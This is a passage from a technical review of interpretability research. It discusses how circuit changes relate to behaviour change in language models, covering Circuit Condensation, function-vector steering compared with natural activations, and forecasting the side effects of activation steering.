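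Removing the matched components did far more damage than removing the bridge subsets. It also greatly reduced accuracy on the simple proofs, in most cases to nearly zero, so both kinds of proof seem to need these components. The bridge components stand out because removing them preserves accuracy on the simple proofs, even though the model depends more on other components.

Sheng and Fu summarise this with a selectivity score, the loss on the combined proof minus the average loss on its simple parts. They then subtract the score of the matched control components from that of the bridge subset. This difference can be misleading. In the dense model, replacing every bridge component for "(p or q) or r" had no effect on the combined proof, yet the bridge subset scored 70 points higher than the control. The control's score was very negative because replacing its components damaged the simple proofs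 much more than the combined one.

The effect of replacing bridge components also varied between models. In the other three models tested, replacing all the bridge components lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point in 9 of 15 cases. These experiments measured how much the final model's accuracy depends on these components, which doesn't show what reinforcement learning changed. A reset test would address that by giving the bridge components their activations from just before reinforcement learning and checking how much of the gain disappears.

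### Shrinking a circuit while keeping the answers

*Circuit Condensation* trains a model to use a smaller circuit while keeping its behaviour the same, so it directly tests whether a circuit can change without a matching change in behaviour. The method starts with all edges and repeats four steps:

1. Score the remaining edges with a version of EAP-IG.
2. Remove the lowest-scoring 30%, replacing what they carried with values from the corrupted prompt.
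3. Train a LoRA adapter so that the model's output distribution, using only the remaining edges, matches that of the original model.
4. Keep the smaller circuit only if task accuracy falls by no more than 5 percentage points and perplexity on other text rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise, undo the step and try a smaller cut.

The paper tests four behaviours, including the Mary and John task and subject–verb agreement, in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. The final circuits were smaller than those EAP-IG found in the original models in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour, by a factor of 8.1 on average. They still gave the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test prompts.

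Part of this reduction could have come from the repeated search rather than the training. Without any weight changes, the same search gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32 combinations, by a factor of 7.4 on average, so most of the reduction required training. For a more direct comparison, the paper applied one search method to the original and trained models. The circuit for the Mary and John task shrank by a median factor of 16, and those for the other behaviours shrank by factors of 2 to 8 when training targeted them.

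A median of 100% of the condensed circuits' edges were already in the circuits that EAP-IG found in the original models, compared with 8% for random sets of edges. A circuit that lies entirely inside another 8.1 times as large has a Jaccard index of only 0.12 with it, so someone who looked only at the index might wrongly conclude that training had replaced the circuit.

The trained models rely on these edges. On the Mary and John task, removing the condensed circuit reduced accuracy from 99% to 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while removing the same number of random edges left it at 98%. The contrast was less clear for subject–verb agreement, where accuracy fell from 74% to 22% without the circuit and to 62% without the random edges.

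A smaller graph doesn't necessarily mean a simpler computation, because training may have moved some of the computation into the remaining heads and MLPs or the adapter, where the edge count doesn't measure it. The method also trains the model to preserve its outputs, unlike ordinary fine-tuning. It therefore shows that a circuit can shrink without a matching change in behaviour, but not how often this happens after ordinary fine-tuning.

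### Steering without the natural activation

Two interventions can also change behaviour by similar amounts but have quite different internal effects. Shih and colleagues built a function vector for the first version of their state-tracking task by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads. Adding this vector to the model produced the desired next state in 64% of cases, compared with 80% for editing the bit. But the two changes had a median cosine similarity of only 0.25, and between 6% and 13% of the function vector's squared length lay in the directions used for the edit.

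They then asked whether function vectors imitate the activations a model normally has when it does a task. They tested Qwen2.5-7B on changing verbs from present to past tense, and Llama 3.1 8B on translating English words into Spanish. Each prompt gave ten examples followed by a new word. The correct version paired each example word with its right answer. The shuffled version attached the same answers to the wrong words, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task.

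The researchers ran the shuffled prompt and intervened on its last token at block 7 in Qwen and block 8 in Llama. For comparison, they replaced that token's activation with the one from the correct prompt from this block onward. The scores below give the increase in the right answer's log-probability relative to a wrong answer's, as a fraction of the increase from this replacement.

| Intervention | Qwen | Llama |
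|---|---|---|
| Correct-prompt activation at one block | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector scaled to the natural difference | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural difference scaled up to the function vector's length | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Another task's function vector, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random vector, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Replacing the last block's output determines the logits of the answer's first token, so the reference had to work for at least that token. It provides a scale for the other effects but doesn't locate the task in any particular layer.

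Inserting the natural activation at one block had almost no effect, while the function vector had a large one. The vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural difference between the two prompts at that block in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. It stopped working when reduced to the natural size. Yet the reference, which used naturally occurring activations, moved the answer further than the function vector did, so the size of a change in activations is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour.

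The controls of equal length show how much the direction mattered. In Llama, only the right function vector had a clear positive effect. In Qwen, a vector for another task worked at least as well, and even a random vector had about a third of the effect. A researcher who tested only the intended vector in Qwen would have greatly overestimated how specific it was. (The two models also had different tasks, so the contrast need not reflect a general difference between Qwen and Llama.)

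These results don't rule out that steering imitates a natural state somewhere else. The other tokens still came from the shuffled prompt, and they could have overridden the inserted activation in later layers. The function vectors are also made from the outputs of heads in later layers than the ones where the researchers added the vectors. The unsteered model's activations may not yet have encoded the task at those earlier layers, leaving little for the insert test to transfer.

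In a cancellation test, the researchers added a function vector at its usual layer and subtracted the same vector at a later one. Subtraction removes the vector from the residual stream but leaves whatever the layers in between have computed from it. If those layers had quickly turned the vector into a lasting representation of the task, its effect should have survived the subtraction.

Subtracting the added vector early eliminated the steering effect in all 14 cases tested. Much of the effect remained only when the subtraction was delayed until about block 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. The model therefore seems to need the vector through much of the network. This fits the refusal experiments, in which removing the vector's direct contribution to later attention heads or MLPs greatly weakened steering. The subtraction test does not identify which components use the vector, but a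 circuit comparison could help.

### Effects outside the target behaviour

So far, behavioural change has mostly meant change in one target behaviour. An intervention with a small effect on that behaviour could still have large effects on others, so a circuit change that seems too large for the change in the target behaviour may reflect effects that nobody measured.

*Circuit Condensation* limits the rise in perplexity to 5% on one set of texts, but perplexity rose by a median of 9% on WikiText-2, which was not used in training. The median circuit sizes for the three behaviours that training had not targeted did not change, so measuring them would not have revealed that the model had become worse at predicting ordinary text.

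A gain on the target task can also be limited to one problem format. In one set of Sheng and Fu's proof models, reinforcement learning raised average accuracy from 63% to 96% on problems in the familiar format, but accuracy stayed below 3% on problems with unfamiliar distractors, labels or order. Sheng and Fu therefore limit their circuit findings to the familiar format.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured side effects much more broadly in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They listed 67 behaviours, such as concision, thoroughness and refusal, and studied Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. They found working steering vectors for 47 to 52 of the behaviours, depending on the model. They tested each vector at five strengths on 96 prompts, including coding problems, angry complaints and possibly harmful requests. A separate language model scored every answer from 1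 to 4 for each of the 67 behaviours.

For each pair of behaviours, they estimated how steering behaviour i affects behaviour j:

M(i, j) = average over prompts of the slope of j's score against i's steering strength

These numbers form a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured behaviour. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of steering strengths, while random vectors changed scores by about 0.007 points.

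A single pattern, which runs roughly from brief to elaborate answers, accounts for about 64% of the variation in the matrix. A steering vector that makes a model more thorough should therefore also change many other behaviours linked to longer and more detailed answers. A researcher who measured only thoroughness might find a large circuit change and attribute all of it to that behaviour.

Side effects can also depend on which of two behaviours is steered. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. In 18% to 26% of the pairs with significant effects in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs. Cosine similarity between two vectors is the same in either order, so it can't predict differences between the two directions. Even the best variant that Ong and colleagues tested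 explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

### Can internal measurements predict side effects?

To forecast side effects without steering the model, Ong and colleagues used a few thousand activations or fewer from ordinary text. They first learned a matrix W that predicts a later layer's activations from those at the steering layer. They then trained a linear probe r(j) for each behaviour, which estimates its score from the later activations. If v(i) is the steering vector, the forecast is

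M̂(i, j) = r(j)ᵀ W v(i)

W estimates how the steering vector changes as it passes through the layers, and the probe estimates how the resulting vector affects the other behaviour. Unlike cosine similarity, the prediction can depend on which behaviour in a pair is steered and which is measured. The table shows the average rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects when the steered behaviour was new to the method.

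| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Forecast from unsteered text | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Same probes with the measured activation change | 0.327 | 0.447 | 0.343 |
| Repeated measurement of the side effects | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |

The forecast was better than cosine similarity but far from the consistency of the measurements. For the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, it got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was less useful for predicting size. Averaging how strongly each behaviour responds to other steering vectors identified the largest effects better, but calculating that average requires steering the model first.

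The third row is especially relevant to circuit comparisons. In this test, the researchers steered the model and measured the change in its activations at the later layer instead of estimating it with W. The predictions hardly improved. Even with an accurate measurement of an internal change, researchers therefore still need to know how the rest of the model turns that change into behaviour.

The behavioural scores came from a language model, and a second model's scores agreed closely with them. But in a blind test on 15 of the main behaviours, human ratings reproduced the first model's ordering for only four. Some of the apparent side effects may therefore be changes that affect a language model's scores but that people don't notice.

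The forecasting method uses internal activations but isn't a circuit measure, because it treats all the layers between the steering point and the probe as a single linear step and doesn't identify the heads or MLPs involved. Ong and colleagues did not compare it with any circuit measure, so their results don't show whether one could predict side effects better.

A good way to test this would be to find the circuit through which each steering vector acts and check whether it predicts a held-out row of the cross-effect matrix. Measuring the overlap between two steering circuits with the Jaccard index would have the same weakness as cosine similarity, because the index gives the same value whichever circuit comes first. A more promising approach would be to insert the activation changes from one vector's circuit into the original model and measure their signed effect on the logits for another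 behaviour. To be useful, this measurement would have to predict side effects better than the simple forecast from unsteered text.
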